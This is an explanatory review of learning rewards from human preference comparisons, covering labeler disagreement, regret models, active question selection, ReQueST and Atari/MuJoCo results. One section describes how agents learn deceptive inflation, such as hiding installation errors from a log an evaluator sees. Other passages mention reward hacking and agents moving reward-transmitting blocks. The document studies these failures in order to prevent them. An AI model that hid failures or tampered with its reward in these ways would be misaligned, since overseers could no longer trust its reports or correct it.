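Even the people who designed the tasks disagreed on almost 40% of the questions. All four options came from the same language model and were often similar. In the summary task, one summary might be accurate but leave out an important point, while another might cover everything clumsily, so people had to decide which flaw was worse.

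Some of this disagreement is random error, such as a slip or a near-tie that the same person might decide differently tomorrow. Collecting more answers averages it out. If 60% of people would prefer A to B, the share in a sample of 100 answers is typically off by about five percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. Systematic error pushes many people's answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

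The agreement figures hint at systematic error. If the labelers wanted the same thing as the researchers and only made more random mistakes, a labeler should agree more often with a researcher than with another labeler, because the researcher makes fewer mistakes. In the sentiment task, labelers did agree more often with the researchers (44%) than with each other (38%). In the summary task, however, they agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38% of the time, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers didn't. The sample is small and the difference could be chance, but the researchers noticed that their summary labelers tended to reward copied sentences, which would produce this pattern.

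Scale AI's test questions could not have removed such an error. They compare each freelancer's answers with those of the trusted labelers, so they catch carelessness but not a habit that the trusted labelers share.

Ziegler and colleagues doubt that averaging more answers would solve all the practical problems of an ambiguous task. They suggest asking a less ambiguous question instead. A labeler could describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, without weighing one flaw against another. Two labelers may name different problems and still agree that both are real, which would make careless work easier to spot. They left this idea for later work and did not test it.

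### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People's answers depart systematically from the formula's assumption that they compare the summed reward in each clip. The reward in a short clip can be a poor guide to how good the behaviour was. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Stone and several colleagues, gives an example in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping an imminent crash with only a scrape. The summed reward favours the first clip because only the second car has lost any reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

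The researchers propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. In an environment without chance, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

and the probability of preferring clip A is 1 / [1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))]. For example, take a maze in which every step has a reward of −1, and two clips of two steps that both start five steps from the exit. In clip A, the agent walks towards the exit and ends three steps away. In clip B, it walks away from the exit and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts an even split. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Under the regret model, 98% of answers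 should favour A.

Where chance plays a part, the full version of regret also leaves out luck. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning contains a large reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The researchers think people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

The researchers tested the idea with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and coins, roadblocks and road surfaces brought smaller gains or losses. After playing the game, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed the data of people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers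 from 50 people.

Guessing 50% every time gives an average loss of 0.69 on these answers. The summed-reward model reached 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model described people better, but neither model predicted individual answers well, partly because the data included ties and no model can get below 0.69 on a tie. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which summed reward alone can't explain.

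With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's policies were usually slightly better. These results include an extra batch of comparisons that the researchers collected purely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random ones.

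This evidence comes from one small game without chance events, played by people who had been told the reward. The regret model is also harder to fit, because the value of a state depends on the best policy, which changes whenever the reward model does. In principle, each adjustment to the reward model requires solving the task again. The researchers avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating each state's value from the best of them, for rewards that were weighted sums of known features. Their main experiments did not use deep neural networks as reward models.

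If people answer by regret but researchers fit summed rewards, the reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). An action's advantage is zero if it is the best available and negative otherwise, and a clip's regret is the negative of its summed advantages. A network that outputs each step's advantage therefore fits the answers perfectly under the standard formula.

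In an environment without chance, the advantage of a step from s to s′ is its reward plus V*(s′) − V*(s). This is potential shaping, the harmless change described in the previous section, with V* as the function Φ, so the best policy stays the same. But the learned rewards now depend on the layout of the environment. Suppose the shortest way out of a maze leads through a corridor that somebody later blocks. A reward model that scores each action in a given situation still gives zero for walking forward at the barrier and negative rewards for every other action, so an agent trained on it could push against the barrier forever.

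*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change how people answer so that their answers fit a chosen formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for the whole method.) The paper tests three interventions on people. The first gives them the information they need to apply the formula. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. The second trains them to follow the formula, and the third changes the wording of the question. The new wording moved people towards either summed reward or regret, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of formula and setting. Wording is easy to change, so even a modest effect could be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that answers will fit the formula.

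Much of this problem disappears when people compare complete runs. If two runs start in the same state, reach the end of the task and involve no chance, their regrets differ by the same amount as their summed rewards. The 2025 paper notes that most language-model applications treat a whole response as a single decision, so the two formulas are effectively the same. The choice between them therefore matters most when people judge short clips from the middle of a longer task, as they usually do for robots and games.

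### Judging from a partial view

People can also judge a clip wrongly because they can't see everything that happened. For example, the gripper in OpenAI's 2017 announcement looked from the camera's angle as if it was holding an object when it wasn't, and evaluators rewarded it. Many more evaluators watching through the same camera would probably have given the same answers. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to judge.

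Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of failure into a general theory. They assume that a person sees only some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares clips by the average reward they expect under that belief. If researchers fit the standard formula to these answers, the reward model learns how good behaviour looks to the person. For any policy,

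apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the person rates its behaviour too high or too low. Now compare the policy that looks best with a different policy that really is best. The first has a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward in order to make a better impression. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

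In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the person sees only a log file. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the second installation fails and the log shows no error, the person has to guess whether the agent hid the failure or never attempted the installation. If they rarely suspect a hidden failure, they prefer a log with no error message to one that shows an error, and the agent learns to hide errors.

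In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can add a long report that the person would prefer not to read. If the person suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to write the report every time. Being more suspicious in general therefore doesn't solve the problem, because suspicion discourages hiding in the first example but encourages pointless reports in this one.

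Lang and colleagues propose including the person's beliefs in the formula. They tested this in four versions of the two examples, using a synthetic person whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method never found the best policy, but theirs found it in three of the four versions. They attribute one of these successes to luck. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so the person's answers can't show that one is worse than the other. More data can't remove this ambiguity, and some rewards that fit the answers perfectly still lead the agent to hide errors.

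The method also depends on knowing what a person believes when they see a particular log. If the answers leave no ambiguity of this kind, small mistakes about the beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward. But in real tasks, beliefs differ from person to person and are hard to write down. Other remedies give people a better view. Researchers could combine many easy judgements based on partial information with a few that take more effort and are based on everything that happened, or people could question the agent about what they can't see. The white lines in OpenAI's simulation are a remedy of this type. They worked without a theory of what the evaluators believed, because someone had noticed exactly what the evaluators couldn't see.

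### People who want different things

The standard formula also assumes a single reward behind all the answers, but annotators may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the annotator's identity as one example of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. The instructions an annotator received, or the day of the week, can also be hidden context.

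In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model learned from all the users' answers makes it mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a lot.

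Suppose 80% of users value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while 20% value the grant information at 10 and the other content at 0. On average, the grant information is worth 2 and the other content 0.8. But if everyone picks what they prefer, the other content wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by log 4, or about 1.39. The answers don't show how much the grant information matters to the minority, so collecting more of them would only confirm the 80% figure.

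Ratings would preserve this information in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical values by minimising squared error learns the average value across people. But the values have to be comparable from one person to the next, and Ziegler and colleagues couldn't get such values even from good labelers.

With more than two options, a reward model can rank one option above another that most people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other two 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%.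 The reward model therefore puts B above A, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, the model would have put A first.

This gives people a reason to misreport what they want. If the 60% claim to rank the options A, C, B, then B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. A contractor paid to label clips has little reason to do this, but users whose feedback shapes a product they rely on might.

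As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a distribution of possible scores for each option. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the input affects the answers. They tried this on a dataset of chatbot responses in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model's input didn't include which. The predicted distributions revealed the hidden difference and were wider where the two goals conflicted. When they also penalised responses with uncertain scores, the model was much less likely to give the higher score to a response produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

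Avoiding contested responses makes sense when one of the conflicting goals is to prevent harm. In the college example, avoiding them could make things worse, because the grant information divides users. A distribution of scores can show designers that users disagree, but the designers still have to decide whose preferences should count and how much.

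## Choosing which question to ask next

A comparison between two clips gives at most one bit of information, and many give far less. When both clips show a robot twitching on the floor, the person's answer is close to a coin toss. When one clip shows a clean backflip and the other a fall, the answer is easy to predict. Singling out one reward function among a thousand candidates would take about ten questions even if every answer gave a full bit, and randomly chosen pairs usually give much less.

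There are usually far more pairs available than people have time to judge. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) allowed 60 questions per task from a pool of 150,000 pairs. In active learning, a program picks the questions it estimates will be most informative.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the program has narrowed the reward down to two hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. For any pair of clips, each hypothesis gives a probability that the person will choose clip A. The expected information in the answer is

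I(ω; q) = H(q) − E_ω[H(q | ω)]

where q is the answer, ω is the unknown reward, and E_ω is the average over the hypotheses. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer that is A with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The quantity I is the mutual information between the answer and the reward.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) interpret the first term as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the reward, which comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. A good question has a large first term and a small second one.

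| Chance of choosing A under the two hypotheses | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 60% and 40% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

In the first three rows, the program's overall prediction is 50%, so the answer is as unpredictable as it can be. If both hypotheses give answer A a 50% chance, the person picks at random under either one, and the answer can't favour either hypothesis. If they give A chances of 90% and 10%, an answer of A raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%. At 60% and 40%, the same answer raises it only to 60%, and about 18 such questions give as much information as one 90/10 question. The question in the last row is also useless, because both hypotheses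 confidently predict the same answer.

### Disagreement between reward models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues drew many candidate pairs of clips, had each reward model in their ensemble predict which clip the person would prefer, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

In the example, the two hypotheses can stand for two reward models. The variance of their predicted probabilities is 0 for the 50/50 pair, 0.01 for the 60/40 pair, 0.16 for the 90/10 pair and 0 for the 90/90 pair, so ranking the pairs by this measure of disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by mutual information. But pairs with the same variance can differ in mutual information. Predictions of 99% and 59% have the same variance as predictions of 70% and 30%, but asking about the first pair would yield 0.21 bits and asking about the second would yield 0.12. If the program counts only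 which clip each model favours, it can't distinguish a 60/40 pair from a 90/10 pair.

A more serious problem is that a handful of networks may be a poor sample of the rewards that fit the answers. If they have all learned the same mistake, their predictions agree and the program never selects a question about it.

### Volume removal

Robotics researchers often assume a simpler reward, a weighted sum of known features such as the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles. The program then only has to learn the weights, and it can keep a probability for every possible set of weights, called its belief. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set by the probability of that answer given those weights.

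These products add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the "volume" the answer removed. Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the program should ask the question expected to remove the most volume. This makes sense if people never err, because each answer then eliminates every set of weights that contradicts it, and the best question eliminates half the candidate sets.

Bıyık and colleagues point out that when answers are noisy, volume removal can score a useless question as highly as an informative one. In the two-hypothesis example, an answer of A to the 90/10 question changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.05. This removes half of the total and makes the first hypothesis nine times as likely as the second. If the two clips are identical, the answer changes the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.25. This also removes half of the total, but the hypotheses are still equally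 likely, so the answer provides no information. Both questions get the same score, the highest possible for two options.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question whose options are all identical always gets the maximum score under this rule. But the rule had worked well in earlier studies. They explain that the search for the best question usually gets stuck at a local maximum, where the question happens to be more informative. A more thorough search could therefore make the questions worse.

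Even when the clips differ, they may be too similar for a person to judge. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Volume removal would split the range in the middle by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the speeds, but the person can't see the difference between the two.

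### Information gain and easier questions

Choosing the question with the highest mutual information avoids this, because identical clips get a score of zero, the lowest possible. To compute the score, the program draws M sets of weights from its current belief and calculates, for each candidate pair,

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_ω Σ_q P(q | ω) log₂ [P(q | ω) / P̄(q)]

where P̄(q) is the average probability of answer q over the M samples. The calculation takes about as long as the one for volume removal.

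The program picks one question at a time, because finding the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee for this method, assuming a fixed list of candidate questions and no sampling error. For example, picking about three times as many questions this way as the best possible sequence contains is enough to get 95% of that sequence's information.

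Information gain learned the weights from fewer questions than volume removal in all four simulated environments tested, which included a driving task and a robot that tosses objects into baskets. The tests used 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, particularly early on. They gave only slightly fewer than with random questions, though, so much of this advantage comes from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

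The researchers then tested the rules with 15 people in two of the simulations and 12 people using a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. In every environment, people found the information-gain questions easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. No group answered random questions, so the study shows which of the two rules is better but not how much either improves on choosing questions at random.

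Two additions reduce the burden further. The first is an "About Equal" button. To account for it, the researchers add the smallest difference people can notice to the answer formula. At the setting they used, a simulated person shown identical clips presses the button 46% of the time. With this change, identical clips no longer get the maximum score under volume removal. Volume removal performed better as a result, but choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning.

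The second addition is a rule for when to stop asking. Each question has a cost in bits, and the program stops when no remaining question is expected to yield more information than it costs. At a cost of 0.05 bits, a 90/10 question is worth asking and a 60/40 question isn't. The researchers prove that this is the best time to stop if the costs are right, but someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

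### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

In the 2017 loop, people could only be asked to judge clips of what the policy had done. If a car never goes near a cliff, there is no clip of it going over the edge for a selection rule to choose, and the reward model has to predict how bad that would be without any human judgements of it.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate the missing clips with a learned model of the environment. Their method, ReQueST, starts by collecting experience without any human feedback and training a network to predict what happens after each action. The program then searches for an imagined trajectory τ that maximises

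J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, and p(τ) is its probability under the learned model. The number λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program refits the reward model and searches again. When the person is satisfied, an agent uses the two learned models to plan its actions.

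The program creates four kinds of question, each with its own J:

- Trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, to settle open questions about the reward.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly counts as excellent.
- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states.
- Trajectories unlike any that the person has labelled, to cover more of what could happen.

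The high-reward questions let people catch reward hacking, behaviour that scores well only because the reward model is wrong, before an agent acts on it. In a simple navigation task, the first demonstrations led up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction would be even better. The program therefore generated hypothetical positions in the far corner, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared.

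That task also had a trap. In training, the agent started far from it and almost never reached it, but in the test the agent started close to the trap and had to go around it to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods asked only about trajectories from the training environment, learned nothing about the trap, and produced agents that failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better than these methods in a car-racing game and in a task of recognising handwritten digits, where the test used digits that never came up in training.

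These results depend heavily on the model of the environment. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the model by hand and let the program place the agent anywhere on the map. In the digit task, they trained the model on all ten digits, including the five that were unavailable to the comparison methods. Both tests therefore show what ReQueST can do when its model already covers the unfamiliar situations, but they don't show whether a model can learn about those situations from ordinary experience. In the racing game, freely imagined trajectories were incomprehensible, so the program had to start from a real image and keep to trajectories that were possible under the model. Synthetic oracles answered the questions in all three tasks.

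### ReQueST with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the method with human contractors in a simulated 3D world, which the agent saw in first person. The agent had to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors explored the world for eight hours each while trying to avoid the edge. A network trained on recordings of their exploration learned to predict future images from the agent's actions. Contractors then judged clips generated by the network, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. They judged 500 clips of random actions, then 200 that the program had optimised for very high or very low predicted reward.

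The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in its best run it fell off the edge more than 900 times during training. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors during the exploration. When the researchers removed the recordings of these falls and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before, so the model could be trained without examples of accidents.

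In another version, two blocks in the arena transmitted the reward, and the agent could change its reward by moving them. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and neglected the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task.

Judging the imagined clips took 10 hours, compared with 160 hours for exploring the world. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, so more curves would not have helped much. ReQueST therefore needs little time for human judgements, because most of the human work goes into building the world model. This is worthwhile if several tasks can share one model, as Reddy and colleagues suggest, or if people already produce suitable recordings in their normal work.

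The researchers didn't learn the whole reward from people, either. They added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple and the agent would otherwise have stood beside it. They didn't test an agent without the 200 optimised clips, so it is also unclear how much these added to the 500 random ones.

Rahtz and colleagues name some tasks that the method may not suit. Only a few experts can fly a helicopter safely, so there may be too few people to collect enough recordings. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so the model would have few near-accidents to learn from. The method also needs people to recognise danger when they see it, which they may not always do if a future system tampers with its reward in ways they can't detect.

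### Aiming questions at what earlier teaching missed

Demonstrations are a good way to start, as the previous section described, but people can't attend to everything while demonstrating. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug upright and away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close the arm comes to people. The robot may then infer that people prefer the arm close, or don't care. If it starts from this belief, it has to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

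Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the robot's belief about the reward before it asks its first question. They use an existing method to sort the task's features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones, based on how much each feature varies in the demonstrations and whether a language model judges it relevant. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain rule picks questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on when answering.

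The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, a kitchen and a desk. They tried every choice of one or two neglected features, which gave 20 configurations, and compared the method with information gain starting from the uncorrected belief. Averaged over the configurations, the corrected belief gave a 13.0% better result after 5 questions and an 11.3% better one after 10. The largest difference was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one configuration.

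Most of this gain seems to come from discarding misleading conclusions. One comparison method asked about the same neglected features but kept the uncorrected belief, and it learned more slowly, so a good selection rule doesn't make up for a wrong starting belief.

The researchers also ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. People found questions with an explanation easier but did not clearly prefer them. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. The researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works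 when the diagnosis is wrong.

The participants' doubts match a problem in the simulations. If people judge only the distance to a person, the program can't learn from their answers how much that distance matters compared with the distance to the laptop. When one feature was neglected, the results of questions with explanations peaked after a few answers and then got worse. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as the program learns, but haven't tested when to do this.

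### When choosing beats chance

Choosing questions at random can work as well as using a selection rule, or better. Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement rule a crude approximation, and some of their tasks went better when they replaced it with random choice. Ibarz and colleagues saw no gain from the rule in Atari.

One likely reason is that researchers want a better policy, and information about the reward is only a proxy for that. Reddy and colleagues describe the ideal measure as how much the agent's performance improves after the reward model learns from the answer. Computing this would mean finding the best policy for every possible updated reward, which is intractable. Simpler measures can waste questions on details of the reward that don't affect the best policy.

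Selecting clips also changes the training data, and a reward model trained on unusual clips may become less accurate on ordinary ones. In the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST beat its competitors only when the test environment differed from the training environment. When the two were the same, using real trajectories worked as well or better.

The results also depend on how well a program estimates its own uncertainty. Scoring questions by information gain requires samples from the program's probability distribution over possible rewards. Sampling is easy for a few feature weights but hard for the thousands of weights in a neural network. Zhou and Biyik reduce the computation by tracking the uncertainty in only 200 directions in the space of weights. They train a network briefly on eight answers, record how its weights change, and extract the 200 directions that account for most of the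 change. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates a bell-shaped distribution over these directions. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas the competing methods reprocess all earlier ones.

The researchers compared the filter with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and a robotic hand that twirls a pen. A program supplied the answers and got 5% to 15% of them wrong. The filter was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and predicted new answers better. For each method, they also compared questions chosen by information gain with random ones. The table shows the difference between the two in a normalised score, which measures how well the reward model predicted new answers as the questioning went on.

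| How the program represents uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Bell curve around the best-fitting weights (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

So choosing questions helped the ensemble a great deal but made no significant difference to the filter. With chosen questions, the filter scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Subtracting its own gain of 0.01 suggests that even with random questions, it would have stayed ahead of an ensemble with chosen ones. On these tasks, a better method of learning from the answers was worth more than better questions. (Part of the filter's lead existed before the first question, because it started from a better initial belief.)

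The better predictions did not lead to better behaviour either. Policies trained on the reward models from all five methods performed about equally well, and they matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. None of the methods predicted crowd workers' answers well, which the researchers attribute to the workers' differing preferences. The filter assumes a single annotator. The researchers report better results on recordings of real robots, where each complete run counted as a success or a failure.

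Active selection helps most when people can answer only a few dozen questions and the important events are rare. In the apple task, only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so 60 random clips would contain about one example. A program that can find or create more examples has a clear advantage. With thousands of answers, even random selection would include many such events. Active selection then helps less, and an inaccurate estimate of uncertainty can make it worse than random selection.

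## What the method achieved in simulated games and robots

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks with a known reward, which they never showed the agent. They aimed only to come close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, using a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons.

### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent had to balance one or two pendulums, reach for a target with an arm, or move a hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant" to the right. A fall usually ends a run in these tasks, but here all runs had the same length, so the researchers replaced the early ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the answers. They also removed the standard penalty for large motor forces, because a person can't see those in a video clip.

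With 700 answers per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Human answers were 50% to 100% as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suspect that the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which gave the agents useful feedback sooner (an effect called reward shaping).

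On the ant task, training on human answers worked clearly better than training on synthetic ones, because the people had a better rule to follow. The researchers told the contractors to prefer an upright robot and to compare speeds only if both robots or neither were upright. The true reward, which was used to produce the synthetic answers, also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

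The other instructions were also precise. When contractors compared two clips of the hopper, they had to check how far a particular joint moved to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied, how high it was. For the arm, they had to prefer a clip where it stayed at an intermediate distance from the target to one where it was close for a while and then far away. These experiments show that people can communicate a goal that somebody has already put into words.

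### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents learned from the screen, so the researchers blacked out the score, which would have revealed the reward. They also hid the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. Contractors played each game for five minutes before judging clips, and gave 5,500 answers per game. The synthetic runs used up to 5,500 answers as well. (One sentence in the paper gives 350, 700 or 1,400, apparently copied from the robot experiments. Other passages, and a table by Ibarz and colleagues, give 3,300 and 5,500.)

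The results in the games were more mixed than for the robots. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic answers were enough to match training on the true reward or come close. In Seaquest and Q*bert, agents trained on synthetic answers learned more slowly but eventually got near that level. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached it.

In most games, human answers worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that the gap may come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, or uneven working hours, which concentrated the answers on a few stages of training. Training with human answers clearly failed in Q*bert, where the agent got stuck on the first level.

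In Enduro, agents trained on human answers scored higher than agents trained on synthetic answers or the true reward. The agent earns points by overtaking cars, which rarely happens when it acts at random. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, so the agent learned even from attempts that fell short. But this advantage depended on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues later trained agents on synthetic answers alone, using a different algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and scored 1,400 to 1,600 in Enduro. The 2017 algorithm had scored 0 with synthetic answers. In BeamRider, the 2017 algorithm did better, scoring about 10,000 points compared with 3,000 to 4,000 for the later one. A poor score can therefore come from the algorithm that trains the policy, even when the reward model is good.

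Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours that had no written reward. The robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The cheetah learned to run on one leg with 800 answers in under an hour. The Enduro agent trained to keep level with other cars did so for much of each run, but had trouble when the background changed.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. They used 700 synthetic answers per run for the robots and about 5,500 for Atari.

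Asking every question at the start of training gave poor results because the policy later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, where the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. In Pong this produced endless rallies, which a later section explains. Using single frames instead of clips, or exact scores instead of comparisons, also made learning harder for the robots.

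Other parts of the method mattered less. The test that used one reward model instead of three also had to choose questions at random, because the selection rule depended on differences between the models' predictions, so the test couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. Ibarz and colleagues later used neither the ensemble nor the selection rule, so neither is essential.

All these tests used an oracle that never makes a mistake, so they can't show how much an ensemble or a regularisation penalty helps when some answers are wrong, which is when such safeguards should matter most.

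### Why some games needed demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added three games that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They trained each agent for 50 million steps with 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 answers.

Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. An agent that acts at random almost never scores in these games, so most pairs of clips are ties, and a reward model trained on ties can't guide the policy toward better play. The policy keeps acting at random, and the next pairs of clips are just as uninformative. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the clips only show what the agent has already done.

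Demonstrations solve this by taking the agent to the places where points are scored. An expert game tester recorded three to nine games of each title. The policy began by learning to copy these recordings, so its first clips already included some successes for the reward model to learn from. The recordings stayed in the policy's training data throughout, and an extra loss pushed the estimated value of the expert's action above those of the alternatives by a fixed margin.

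In some runs, the program also created answers from the demonstrations. It paired each of the agent's first clips with a random demonstration clip and marked the demonstration clip as better. With the full schedule, this added 1,000 answers without asking anyone. The added answers helped in the three games that are hard to explore. They hurt in Breakout because the expert never used the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel and bounce the ball around behind the wall.

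The table compares average scores. The learned rewards come from synthetic answers, and the runs in the last two columns also use demonstrations. A dash means the researchers give no figure.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only (6,800) | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic answers | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
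| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. (According to the paper's results section, it beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, which would make eight.) In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation unless the program also created answers from the demonstrations.

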